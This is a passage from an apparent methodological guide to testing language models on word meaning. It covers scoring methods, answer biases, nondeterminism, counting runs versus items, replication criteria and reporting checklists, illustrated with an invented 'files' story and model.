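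*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) shows how much results can depend on whether token log-probabilities are summed or averaged. Standard Ukrainian requires a special form of a name when addressing someone, so Oleh becomes "Olezhe". These forms are on average about half a token longer than the ordinary ones. Across 19 models, the correct form scored higher 15 per cent of the time by the sum and 32 per cent by the mean. For one model adapted to Ukrainian, the figures were 56 per cent by the sum and 95 per cent by the mean.

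The mean isn't always better, however. On subject-verb agreement, which the models handle well, it lowered average accuracy from 95 to 89 per cent. A word can score higher under the mean merely because it splits into several tokens. Once the first token has appeared, the rest may be almost certain, which raises the average. Babarytskyi and colleagues report both scores, which is sensible wherever lengths differ.

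For forced choices and yes/no questions, the usual score is the difference between the options:

m = log P(option 1 | question) − log P(option 2 | question)

With a probability of 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", *m* is about 0.85. The score assumes that the model would begin its reply with one of the options. If it would instead begin "Based on the story", both options may have tiny probabilities, and the difference between them may be a poor guide to the answer it would eventually write. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by adding "My answer is" before measuring.

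### Preferences for "yes", for a position and for particular words

Some models lean towards "yes" whatever the question, as Dentella and colleagues reported of the models they tested in 2023. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after Dana's full check and 0.8 after her half check. At temperature zero it answers "yes" both times, so a tester who records only the words will see no effect of context.

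Hu and Levy guarded against this bias with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate on items where "yes" is correct and the success rate on items where "no" is correct. A model that always says "yes" scores 50 per cent. Pasternak instead counts a pair as correct when

log P(yes | good) + log P(no | bad) > log P(yes | bad) + log P(no | good)

A constant bias towards "yes" adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. If the full check is the good case and the half check is the bad one, the model in the example passes by this rule, though it scores only 50 per cent on balanced accuracy. Its probabilities change with what Dana knew, but not enough to change the answer a user would receive. The tester has to decide whether the claim is about the model's probabilities or its answers.

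In a forced choice, the model may favour an option's position or its letter. Babarytskyi and colleagues therefore showed each model every sentence pair twice, with the order swapped, and measured how often it chose the same sentence both times. Ten of the 19 models did so for fewer than 5 per cent of pairs, which means they almost always named the same letter. No model without instruction training reached 20 per cent.

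One of those untrained models, a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, still scored 85 per cent for accuracy. Babarytskyi and colleagues attribute this to its preference for a position, but that seems hasty. Their accuracy score averages the difference *m* over both orders, as Song and colleagues also do, so a fixed preference for one letter cancels out. Suppose "A" has an advantage of 3 and the correct sentence an advantage of 0.5. The difference in favour of the correct sentence is then 3.5 when it is labelled A and −2.5 when it is labelled B, which averages 0.5. A model with only a letter preference would average about zero and get roughly half the pairs right. The 85 per cent suggests that the sentences did affect the probabilities, even though the model would usually have written the same letter.

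Length and position can also combine to favour one method over another. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested the kind of inference that the files test uses, on 60 pairs of weaker and stronger words. One item asks whether "The movie is good" suggests that the movie is not excellent. Small models from two families drew the inference far more often when prompted than when measured directly, and some came close to 100 per cent when the prompt included both conclusions. But "The movie is not excellent" was always option 1, so a preference for the first option counted as success. In the direct measurement, the same sentence is a word longer than the alternative, which lowers its probability. Both features favour Cho's result, and we can't tell from the study how much of the gap they explain.

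Swapping the order doesn't deal with preferences for particular words. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, designed a test of Google's Gemma 4 E4B that separates these preferences from the effects of position and framing. The model read two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", two ways of managing a project. In the framed conditions one text was an older official guideline and the other a recent team update. The model then had to choose a word. Fitch measured its preference for "Waterfall" over "Agile" in nats, the units of the natural logarithm, where 1 nat means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Each pair of words went through four arrangements, shown here with invented values:

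| First text | Second text | Preference for "Waterfall" |
|---|---|---|
| Older: Agile | Recent: Waterfall | e₁ = 1.5 |
| Recent: Waterfall | Older: Agile | e₂ = 2.1 |
| Older: Waterfall | Recent: Agile | e₃ = 0.1 |
| Recent: Agile | Older: Waterfall | e₄ = −0.5 |

Three averages then separate the influences:

word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄) / 4 = 0.8

framing as recent = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄) / 4 = 1.0

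position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄) / 4 = −0.3

The negative value for position means that the model favours the text it read first. Of the 1.8 average in the first two rows, 0.8 comes from a preference for the word "Waterfall". A tester who only swapped the order would have just those two rows and might attribute the whole 1.8 to the recent update.

In Fitch's cleanest condition, with 13 pairs of words, framing had an effect of 1.054 nats and position an effect of −0.265 nats, while the average word preference was close to zero. In pilot runs without the full design, word preferences produced a spurious difference of 1.58 nats, about six times the position effect. Fitch includes that figure only as an illustration, because the pilot data did not meet the study's standards. The model favoured the first text in all ten conditions, but the effect varied fivefold with the wording, from −0.172 to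 −0.884 nats. The study covers one small model and one vocabulary, so its method will apply more widely than its effect sizes.

A forced-choice version of the files test needs four items for the same reason. Each version of the story, one with the full check and one with the half check, should appear once with "not all" as option A and once with it as option B. Any general preference for the words "not all" then affects both versions, and comparing them removes it.

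### Parsing, refusals and graders

When the model writes its answer, the experimenter has to convert the text into a score, and simple rules can easily get this wrong. A script that searches for "yes" will find it in "I can't give a yes or no answer". A model may also begin with "Yes" and withdraw it two sentences later. The record should include the exact wording of the question, the permitted answers, whether the prompt listed them, and a parsing rule precise enough for someone else to run, ideally as code.

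The tester should decide how to count refusals and hedges before seeing the results. If a hundred runs yield 60 "yes", 20 "no" and 20 replies that give neither, the rate of "yes" is 60 per cent of all runs or 75 per cent of the clear answers. Dropping the unclear replies is especially risky in the files test, because "We can't tell from this" is arguably the best answer after a half check. A rule that discards it as a refusal removes the responses that show sensitivity to what Dana knew. The tester should record the number of unclear replies in each version. The tester can also offer "can't tell" as a third option, but should record this because it changes the task.

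Technical failures need counting too. For three of Babarytskyi and colleagues' models, a numerical overflow turned all 1,444 sentence scores into "not a number". A script that only compared the values would have marked every item wrong.

A person or another language model has to grade free-text answers. For the files test, the grader has to count "at least one file is still there" as drawing the inference and "some, possibly all, are gone" as not drawing it. If the grader is a model, the record should include its name, version and full instructions, because it has biases of its own. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported that language models acting as evaluators favour text they generated themselves. If possible, the material given to the grader should not show which version of the story a reply came from.

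The tester should also have people score a sample of the same replies and report how well the grader agrees with them. A raw percentage can flatter. Suppose grader and person each mark 90 of 100 replies as containing the inference and agree on 90 replies. Two graders who marked replies at random at those rates would agree on 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

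Corrected for chance, agreement here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, much lower than the raw 90 per cent. Agreement between people is also worth reporting, since a grader can hardly match human judgement more closely than people match each other. Two of the three Ukrainian researchers checked a quarter of their sentence pairs without seeing the answer key, and reached a kappa of 0.963. The check also exposed an error in the key. Both researchers rejected its answer on four pairs, all of which depended on the same two words for "probably", and they removed that group from the test.

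## The respondent: which system answered, and how many times

The last part of a complete record must identify the system precisely enough for someone else to put the same question to it. The tester also has to report how many times the system answered, and decide what is being counted.

### What identifies the system

A language model consists of billions of learned numbers, called weights, and software that computes with them. A change to either can change the answers.

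| Entry in the record | Why the answers may depend on it |
|---|---|
| Dated model version | Versions sold under one name can have different weights |
| Provider | Several companies may run the same open model with different software |
| Numerical precision | Storing weights with fewer digits saves memory but slightly changes the scores |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, and limits on which tokens the software may draw, change how often each answer appears |
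| Reasoning effort | Many models let the tester choose how much reasoning precedes the answer |
| Tools | A model with a search tool may find the test item online |
| Software and hardware | They determine the order of the arithmetic, and so the rounding |
| Date of access | It may be the only clue that the provider changed something |

Published checklists include much of this. The one completed in *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) also has an item on whether each question went to the model separately or within a continuing chat.

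A product name such as "ChatGPT" provides almost none of the information these entries need. Even the names in a commercial developer interface can be ambiguous. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) that OpenAI offers GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-pro and GPT-5.5-chat-latest, among others, and that it silently switches the names containing "latest" to newer versions. Such a name is an alias, and two testers who use it a month apart may be testing different models. Lin gives the example of Chen and colleagues, who in 2023 found substantial differences between the March and June versions of GPT-4 on several tasks.

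Recording the settings that the tester requested may not be enough either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested language models on a graduate economics exam. Its script requested temperature zero on every call, but the setting had no effect on some of the models. DeepSeek warns in its documentation that setting the temperature on its reasoning model "will not trigger an error but will also have no effect". A record that gives "temperature 0" for this model would correctly report what the script requested but misstate how the model ran.

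### When a version changes or disappears

Companies also retire models. Once a version is gone, other researchers can still reproduce a result from the saved responses, but nobody can replicate it with the same respondent or ask that respondent new questions.

Researchers can put the same items to a model's successor. If it gives similar answers, the finding is not peculiar to the old version. If it gives different ones, the original result may have been a fluke or the new model may really behave differently, and researchers can't tell which from the responses alone.

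Timoneda and Vallejo Vera describe an earlier study in which Barrie, Palmer and Spirling gave the same labelling tasks to the same models repeatedly over several months. The answers varied enough to affect the statistical conclusions, except those from a Llama model installed on the researchers' own equipment, which varied less than the human coders did. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and keep its weights. A tester can archive the exact files, record the numerical precision and software used, and run the same model years later.

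Timoneda and Vallejo Vera therefore recommend putting open-weight models at the centre of research. This is good advice for researchers who use a model to label texts, since any accurate model will do. It helps less when a tester wants to know how a particular commercial model uses "some", because the tester has to test that model. The tester can still include an open-weight model too, so that part of the study stays repeatable.

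### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

The same input often gives different outputs even at temperature zero, where the software draws nothing at random. This happens because of how computers add numbers.

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model with a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and stores 1,000; adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it stores as 1,010.

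Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the order varies mostly because the number of requests a server handles together varies. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the last digits of the scores change with the number of other people using the service, even when the tester's prompt stays the same. Many people assume the cause is that a graphics processor, or GPU, does thousands of calculations at once and they finish unpredictably, but a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication a thousand times gets exactly the same result every time.

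These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens have nearly equal scores. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, rounding will not reverse their order. But a long answer is likely to contain a near-tie somewhere, and once one token differs, every later token has a different context. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference near the start can lead to a different chain of thought and a different final answer. Changing the number or type of GPUs, or the batch size, also had such effects.

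Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt a thousand times at temperature zero on a large open-weight model and got 80 different texts, according to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values that reviews this work. When the software added numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all thousand texts were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes this option, now available in the open serving program SGLang. It reduces speed by roughly a third, according to *GYROval*. Commercial interfaces don't guarantee identical outputs, and Anthropic says in its documentation that identical inputs may give different outputs even at temperature zero.

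The rounding affects the probabilities before any token is drawn, so reading them directly does not avoid the problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures how the probabilities vary across batch sizes and GPUs. A tester who reports log probabilities should therefore repeat at least some of the measurements.

Setting the temperature to zero can also increase the variance between stories. Suppose that at temperature 1 the probability of "yes" varies evenly across stories, from 0 to 1. At temperature zero, the model always answers "yes" to a story with a probability of 0.55 and "no" to one with 0.45. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that the variance between stories then triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Runs no longer vary, but the total variance is no smaller than for a single run of each story at temperature 1, and further runs can't reduce it. The average can also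 shift, from 2/3 to 3/4 in another of Miller's examples. He advises testers to leave the temperature alone unless they want to know how the model behaves at the new setting.

### One subject or a thousand

Suppose a tester runs the full-check story a thousand times and gets 700 "yes" answers. If each answer had come from a different person, this would be a large experiment.

A thousand runs of the same prompt can reasonably be counted as a thousand observations, because each run can start with no trace of the others. This is impossible with a human participant who has already heard the question. Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this lets researchers directly measure a kind of variation that is usually hidden in studies of people. If the claim is that this version answers "yes" to this exact prompt about 70 per cent of the time, the tester has a thousand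 independent observations and a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

The runs have to be separate. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models decision problems in Korean and sometimes fed a model's previous answer back to it. Decisions flipped at rates from 0.01 to 0.85, depending on the model. Lin also warns that some research software stores replies and returns the stored copy when a question is repeated, which would make the model look perfectly consistent.

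The case for counting one subject is that every run uses the same weights. If training has given the model an odd way of using "some", it will appear in all thousand answers. Treating the responses as independent participants is an error that Lin calls pseudoreplication, and it makes chance results look significant. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids this error by counting a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting the rows separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

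Some researchers try to get many subjects out of one model by assigning personas, telling it in the prompt to answer as a retired nurse, then as a law student, and so on. They argue that the model may have learned how different people talk, because its training text came from a vast number of people. But a persona only adds text to the context and leaves the weights unchanged, so a hundred personas are one model answering in a hundred contexts chosen by the tester. Lin reports that models' responses vary less than people's, and that simulated crowds have failed to reproduce the "wisdom of crowds", in which the errors of many separate guesses cancel out, because the simulated errors were not independent.

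Personas can support a claim about people only if the tester compares their answers with those of real people. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) makes this comparison for a survey and also measures how noisy the human answers are. The study splits the human respondents into random halves and correlates the results of the two halves across questions. If that correlation is *r*, the reliability of the full sample is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), and its square root is the highest correlation we can expect between any prediction and the human results. With *r* = 0.6, the reliability is 0.75 and the ceiling is about 0.87, so a simulation that correlates at 0.8 would be doing very well.

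Using several model families as respondents comes closer to using several people, because their weights really are different. They are still not independent in the way that strangers are. Companies train on overlapping collections of text, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera expect this to reproduce the same blind spots across families. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, estimated how much of a model's behaviour is its own. They measured 12 models and model settings from six companies on nine tests, and compared the way each one's behaviour varied across situations with the average pattern of the others. If the correlation is *r* and the highest correlation that measurement noise allows is *c*, the model-specific share is

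1 − (r / c)²

The share was about 0.04 on a test of knowledge, where the models largely agreed about which subjects were hard, and reached about 0.97 on tests of whether models acting as agents follow a policy. The estimates depend on which models were in the group. A low share doesn't prove the models are near-copies, since unrelated people would also agree about which subjects are hard. None of the nine tests concerned the meanings of words, so a tester can't assume that six families will behave like six separate speakers, or like one.

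Testing only a few models also makes it hard to generalise to others. Lin suggests at least about 20 for a stable estimate of how much models differ, and regards results from fewer than five as descriptions of those models only. In addition, no one draws models at random from a list of all possible ones.

| What the tester varies | What the result can generalise to |
|---|---|
| Runs of one item | Further answers from the same system to the same item |
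| Items | Similar items, put to the same system |
| Personas | The same system with similar persona instructions |
| Personas checked against human data | The human population in the comparison, for similar questions |
| Models from several families | Comparable models, if there are enough of them and they differ enough |

In most tests of meaning, the claim is about one model, and the sample that matters is the set of items. Running Dana's story a thousand times supports a claim only about that story. To say how the model handles "some", the tester also needs other stories, such as ones about broken cups, late trains and unpaid bills.

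### Why more runs cannot replace more items

Let *n* be the number of items and *k* the number of separate runs of each. The variance of the mean score is

σ_b² / n + σ_r² / (nk)

where σ_b² is the variance between items in their true rates of "yes", and σ_r² is the average variance between runs of the same item. The formula has the same form as the one for wordings, with items in their place, so only more items can reduce the first term.

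Suppose the model answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time across all stories of this kind, and the rate varies between stories with a standard deviation of 20 points, so σ_b² is 0.04. A single yes-or-no answer has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which leaves 0.17 for σ_r². A tester who can collect a thousand responses could divide them in several ways.

| Stories | Runs of each | Standard error of the mean |
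|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 9.0 points |
| 20 | 50 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 2.4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

With five stories, the standard error cannot fall below 8.9 points, however many runs the tester adds. Running 27 stories once each gives a standard error of 8.8 points, so 27 responses to different stories give a slightly more precise estimate than a million responses to the same five. A tester who treated the thousand responses in the first row as independent would report a standard error of 1.4 points, less than a sixth of the true one.

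The stories must also be different enough to count separately. If all twenty involve a folder, a search and some deleted files, their results may be correlated. Miller found a large effect of this kind in DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions concern only 588 passages. When he accounted for questions sharing a passage, the standard error for one set of results rose from 0.44 to 1.34.

*The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tests models many times on small sets of 30 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. To see how many runs were necessary, the researchers generated 512 answers to each problem and repeatedly drew smaller samples from them. Averages over 16 runs varied by several percentage points, while averages over 128 runs were close together. The extra runs gave a precise score for those 30 problems but could not show how the model would do on another 30, and the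 study's variance formula has no term for the choice of problems.

Sometimes only performance on a fixed set of questions matters. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls this "benchmark accuracy" and calls performance on the wider range of similar questions "generalized accuracy". It also illustrates why an average should be reported with both parts of the variance, between repeated runs of a question and between questions. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On the set about simple tables, the models were more consistent when they repeated a question but differed more from one question to another. The reverse was true on the set about logical fallacies, so additional runs would help more there.

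Wang shows that when a tester compares two models on the same questions, much of the variation in question difficulty cancels out, and variation between runs usually makes up most of what remains. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from the runs. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparisons, including minimal pairs, than for estimating a single rate.

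For estimating a single rate, *Position* (2025) recommends using at least three phrasings of each question and putting the rest of the budget into more questions, because the number of questions affects the variance most. In the files test, that means writing new stories before adding runs of the old ones.

### When a replication has succeeded

If a model's output varies even at temperature zero, a replication can't be required to match the original word for word. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose that it should recover a similar distribution of results. Researchers would run the original study several times and report the mean and the spread. A replication would succeed if its results fell within margins set beforehand, for instance within two standard deviations of the reported mean. Similar limits would apply to the spread, to disagreement on individual items and to any later statistical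 results.

In their own results, three runs of Google's Gemma 4 on a task of labelling political advertisements gave F1 scores of 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144. (F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the true cases it finds; 1 is perfect.) The mean is 0.5132 and the standard deviation about 0.0011, so a replication would have to score between about 0.511 and 0.515 to fall within two standard deviations of the mean. A score of 0.509 would fail, although few people would care about a difference of 0.004 from the mean.

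Three runs are also too few to estimate a standard deviation. Even if a fourth run came from exactly the same normal distribution, it would fall outside limits calculated in this way about 23 per cent of the time. With 20 original runs, this would happen about 7 per cent of the time. If the original runs were identical, as they can be with deterministic software, the standard deviation would be zero and the rule would again require identical results. If the original runs were very noisy, the limits would be so wide that almost any replication would pass.

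The margin also has to fit what the replicator changes. In the invented figures for the files test, 20 stories were run 20 times each and the "yes" rate was 70 per cent. If the tester repeats this whole procedure with the same stories, the results will have a standard deviation of about 2 points, which gives limits of 66 and 74. Those limits don't apply to a second tester who writes 20 new stories to the same recipe, because the new stories are a fresh sample. By the variance formula, each tester's average has a standard error of about 4.9 points as an estimate for stories in general, so the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 7. If the second tester gets 61 per cent, the gap of 9 points is therefore unremarkable, even though it would count as a failed replication under the same-story limits.

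It would be just as wrong to call this a success. An equivalence test, which *M-GATE* (2026) uses to compare models' scores at temperature zero and at their default temperatures, checks whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Suppose both testers had agreed that 10 points would matter. The test succeeds only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and +10 points, but here it runs from about −20 to +3. The data are compatible with no difference and with a large one, so the result is inconclusive. If each tester used 100 stories and ran each one 10 times, the interval would extend less than 6 points either side of the estimate, and the same test could give a clear answer.

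An average can stay the same while individual answers change. The overall rate of "yes" answers will stay at 70 per cent, for example, if as many stories move from "yes" to "no" as move the other way. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera include item-level disagreement among their criteria for this reason. They also warn that a stable result can be wrong, since a faulty parsing rule, for instance, will make the same mistake in every replication.

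## Published checklists and a complete record worked through

Psychologists, software engineers and government evaluators have drawn up lists of what a study of language models should report. None of these lists was written mainly for tests of meaning, but together they cover most of what a second tester would need to give Dana's story to the same model again.

### Who wrote the standards, and what they require

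Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist for behavioural and social science, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on proposals in several rounds. A core team of ten drafted 29 items. In autumn 2025, 68 experts rated each item from "strongly exclude" to "strongly include", and the team then merged and cut items to leave 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted on those 22. The 14 items that received more than two-thirds of the votes entered the checklist, and the other eight are optional.

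All 80 experts wanted authors to give the exact model version, all but one wanted the exact prompts, and 87.5 per cent wanted the system-wide instructions. Far fewer supported discussing whether the model had seen the test material in training (56.2 per cent) or explaining the design of the prompt (36.2 per cent). Conversation transcripts received 53 votes (66.2 per cent), one short of the 54 needed. Several experts later told the team that they had voted against items they valued because those items did not apply to every kind of study. The 14 core items are therefore a minimum, and researchers may leave any of them blank or explain why it does not apply.

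Lin's workflow for psychology starts with the kind of claim a researcher makes. A researcher may use a model as a tool, describe the model's own behaviour, simulate people with it, or treat it as a theory of how human minds work. Each of these claims requires more evidence than the one before. The files test describes a model's own behaviour, so Lin requires evidence that the answers are stable across repeated runs and equivalent wordings, and that the results agree with those of related measures. Lin recommends, but does not require, evidence that the findings extend to other prompts and models. Lin objects that reporting checklists standardise what authors disclose without settling what evidence they need before making a claim.

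*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) separates what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do. Its 22 authors began discussing the guidelines at a meeting in Barcelona in 2024 and later had outside experts review them. Researchers must report the model version, the date, the settings they chose and all their prompts. They should also report default settings and checksums, which are short codes computed from a file that reveal whether it has changed. For most kinds of study, the model's full responses are also something researchers "should" report, so they can often meet every requirement without publishing the answers that support their conclusions.

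Official guidance mostly concerns tests of skill. NIST invited comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft for voluntary use. It has since sought comments on a second draft, about how organisations can build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, based its *Best Practice* (2026) for outside evaluators on the first draft. This guidance leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The files test is closer to that kind than to a test of skill, because a competent respondent can reasonably answer either "yes" or "no".

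### What they cover and what they leave out

| | *GUIDE-LLM* | Lin | Baltes and colleagues | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Exact text | Exact text of the whole set | All prompts (must) | Format, as part of the test protocol |
| Context | System instructions, memory, tools, separate or continuing chat | No separate list | System design, choice of examples, summary of tools (must); full tool descriptions (should) | Should resemble real use where practical |
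| Response task | Processing of outputs and human checks | Unit of analysis, evidence of reliability and validity | Metrics and human checks | Scoring rules and graders, with a human check of a sample |
| Respondent | Version, date, settings, number of runs | Provider, version, date, settings | Version, date, chosen settings (must); defaults and checksums (should) | Settings, as part of the test protocol |
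| Earlier prompts | Nature and extent of changes | Failures and redesigns | Account of development (should) | Every change, its reason and its effect (should) |

None of the four requires the complete input. *GUIDE-LLM* covers the parts of the context most likely to matter, but has no item for the chat template or the final string. Lin's minimum reporting list has no separate entry for the system message or tools. Baltes and colleagues come closest, recommending but not requiring that researchers publish a "session trace", a record of everything that passes between the model and the software around it, including the prompts the model received and the results of any tools.

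A summary of the context is not enough, because a model's answers can depend on what else is in the prompt. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 to +50. They tested two of the models, gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, in three conditions. When each sum had its own prompt, doubling it raised the rating by roughly 12 to 15 per cent on the fitted curves. The increase was 27 to 47 per cent when the prompt also contained the model's earlier ratings, and 83 to 97 per cent when all the sums appeared in one prompt.

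In the second condition, the researchers pasted the earlier ratings into a fresh message for every new sum. Someone filling in a form could therefore correctly enter "separate calls, no memory" for both the first and second conditions, although their results differ greatly. Only the exact prompts show how the two conditions differ, and Marks and Vollberg publish them in their supplement.

The standards are weaker still on prompts that the tester tried and dropped. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera observe that researchers are not expected to report these prompts and don't usually do so, which leaves room for honest error and selective reporting. Suppose a model does not distinguish between Dana's full check and her half check, and a tester uses a statistical test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate. If the tester tries five wordings and reports only the most striking result, the chance of a false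 alarm rises to about 23 per cent, assuming the five results are independent.

The *GUIDE-LLM* form asks authors to describe how they refined their prompts, and whether they planned the changes or made them after seeing results, but this request is in the explanatory notes, which the experts reviewed without voting on them. Baltes and colleagues suggest a changelog with a reason for each revision. They also tell reviewers not to expect a justification of every word, since what matters is whether another team could use exactly the same prompts. The International Network has the strictest rule. Evaluators who refine a test in several steps should document what they changed each time, why, and how the results changed. Even this rule does not explicitly call for the full text of every version, though saving it takes almost no effort.

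Baltes and colleagues cite guidelines for research on human-computer interaction in which Navarro and colleagues recommend less disclosure. Under these guidelines, authors decide which prompts to publish based on how central each is to the paper's claims. That may suit a study that used a language model only to tidy interview notes. In a test of meaning, the prompts are the evidence, so even this more lenient rule would require publishing all of them.

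### A complete record for one item

The record below covers the version of the files story in which Dana checks all twenty files. The model, "Lumen-12B", and the results are invented. The last column shows whether a gap would *block* a replication or only *weaken* it. A gap blocks a replication if the second tester has to guess at something that could easily change the outcome. It weakens one if they can repeat the test but would find it harder to interpret a different result.

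| Part | Field | Entry | If missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Wording under test | "Some of the files were deleted." | Blocks |
| Context | Story | "A folder held twenty files. Dana checked all twenty and then said:" | Blocks |
| Context | System message | None | Blocks |
| Context | Examples, earlier turns, memory, tools | None; every run starts a new conversation | Blocks |
| Context | Chat template | The model's own, without its default date line; final string attached | Weakens |
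| Response task | Question | "Does it follow that not all of the files were deleted? Answer yes or no." | Blocks |
| Response task | Scoring rule | "Yes" or "no" if the reply commits to one, otherwise "unclear"; script attached | Blocks, unless the replies are public |
| Response task | Results | 14 "yes", 4 "no", 2 "unclear"; all 20 replies attached | Blocks any comparison |
| Respondent | Model | Lumen-12B-chat, open weights, release of 14 May 2026, checksum attached | Blocks |
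| Respondent | Sampling | Temperature 1, all tokens allowed, at most 200 tokens, no reasoning before the answer | Blocks |
| Respondent | Software and hardware | 16-bit weights; versions of the serving software and type of GPU attached | Weakens |
| Respondent | Runs and date | 20 separate runs on 5 October 2026 | Weakens |
| History | Earlier wordings | Two other questions, with all replies and the reasons for dropping them | Weakens |
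| History | Choice of story | One of 20, all written before the first run and unpublished at that time | Weakens |

It helps to write "none" for the system message when there wasn't one, because a second tester can't tell from a blank field whether there was no message or the author forgot to mention it.

Saved replies can make up for a missing scoring rule. A reader who has all twenty replies, not just the figure "78 per cent", can calculate the rate of "yes" among all runs (70 per cent) or among the clear answers (78 per cent), and decide whether the two "unclear" replies really were unclear.

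Authors easily leave out the history fields because the test can be run without them. The fields matter when a second tester gets 50 per cent instead of the published 70. If the two dropped questions gave 45 and 52 per cent, the published figure was probably high by chance. If they gave 68 and 73, chance is a less likely explanation, and the second tester should look for a difference in procedure.

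Some of these judgements depend on the kind of model. The date matters little for Lumen-12B, because anyone can check the files against the checksum. For a commercial model that the tester reached through an alias, the date may be the only clue to which version was tested, and losing it could prevent replication. The record for such a model would also list the chat template and the provider's instructions as "unknown", so a second tester could send the same request but could not confirm that the model received the same text.

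A tester who completed only the 14 core items of *GUIDE-LLM* would fill in most of the blocking fields, but might still leave out the full replies and how the stories were chosen. A complete record takes little extra work, because most entries are the same for every story. For twenty stories in two versions, the tester needs one page of shared settings, a file with forty rows, and the replies.

### How often published studies meet such standards

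The available audits come mainly from software engineering, where researchers are used to sharing code. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025), by Florian Angermeir and colleagues, tests whether published studies can be run again. According to Baltes and colleagues' summary, the audit began with 85 papers on language models from two leading conferences in 2024. Eighteen of them used OpenAI's models and supplied their materials. Five of the 18 were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results.

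The outcome might have been better if the auditors had contacted the original authors, who might have supplied missing files, and had not capped their spending at $500. A commercial model may also have changed since the original study, or given different answers by chance, so a failure to match the published figures doesn't prove that the reporting was at fault. The 13 papers that the auditors could not run at all are better evidence of incomplete materials. These were also papers whose authors had shared something, so the other papers are unlikely to be easier to repeat.

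*Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) compares papers from three years of ICSE, the field's main conference. Of 177 empirical studies involving language models, 33 (18.6 per cent) had a badge showing that their materials were available, compared with 213 (41.4 per cent) of the other 515 papers. Authors have to apply for the badge, so some papers without one may still have shared their materials. But this doesn't explain why almost half the language model studies also omitted the settings used to generate the answers.

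Authors most reliably report the facts that take the least effort. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), a review that checked nine elements of reporting, found that authors usually gave the model version and often gave their prompts, but reported settings and methods of checking inconsistently. The papers appeared in established venues, so peer reviewers had not caught the gaps either. Authors also say little about other weaknesses in their methods. Baltes and colleagues cite an audit by Evertz and colleagues of 72 peer-reviewed papers on security and software engineering. Every paper had at least one methodological problem specific to language models, and authors discussed only 15.7 per cent of the problems the audit found.

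### What disclosure costs, and what testers can do about it

Researchers cannot make a complete record of a closed model, however careful they are. Baltes and colleagues tell them to report what they can see, to name the rest as a limitation, and to include an open model as a baseline. They accept that a study of an opaque system can make a real contribution, but they consider the contribution weaker the less of the system anyone can inspect.

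Testers can lose access even to an open model if they use it through someone else's service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits its own earlier results on whether models describe the structure of a prompt consistently. The researchers retried all fifteen models named in the study on 17 August 2026, and ten no longer responded. One of the retired models was a version of Gemma 3, whose weights anyone can download. The audit also shows that readers can learn a lot from a good archive after the models have gone. The researchers rechecked seven claims and assumptions, and only one remained strongly supported. They found every failure in data they already had.

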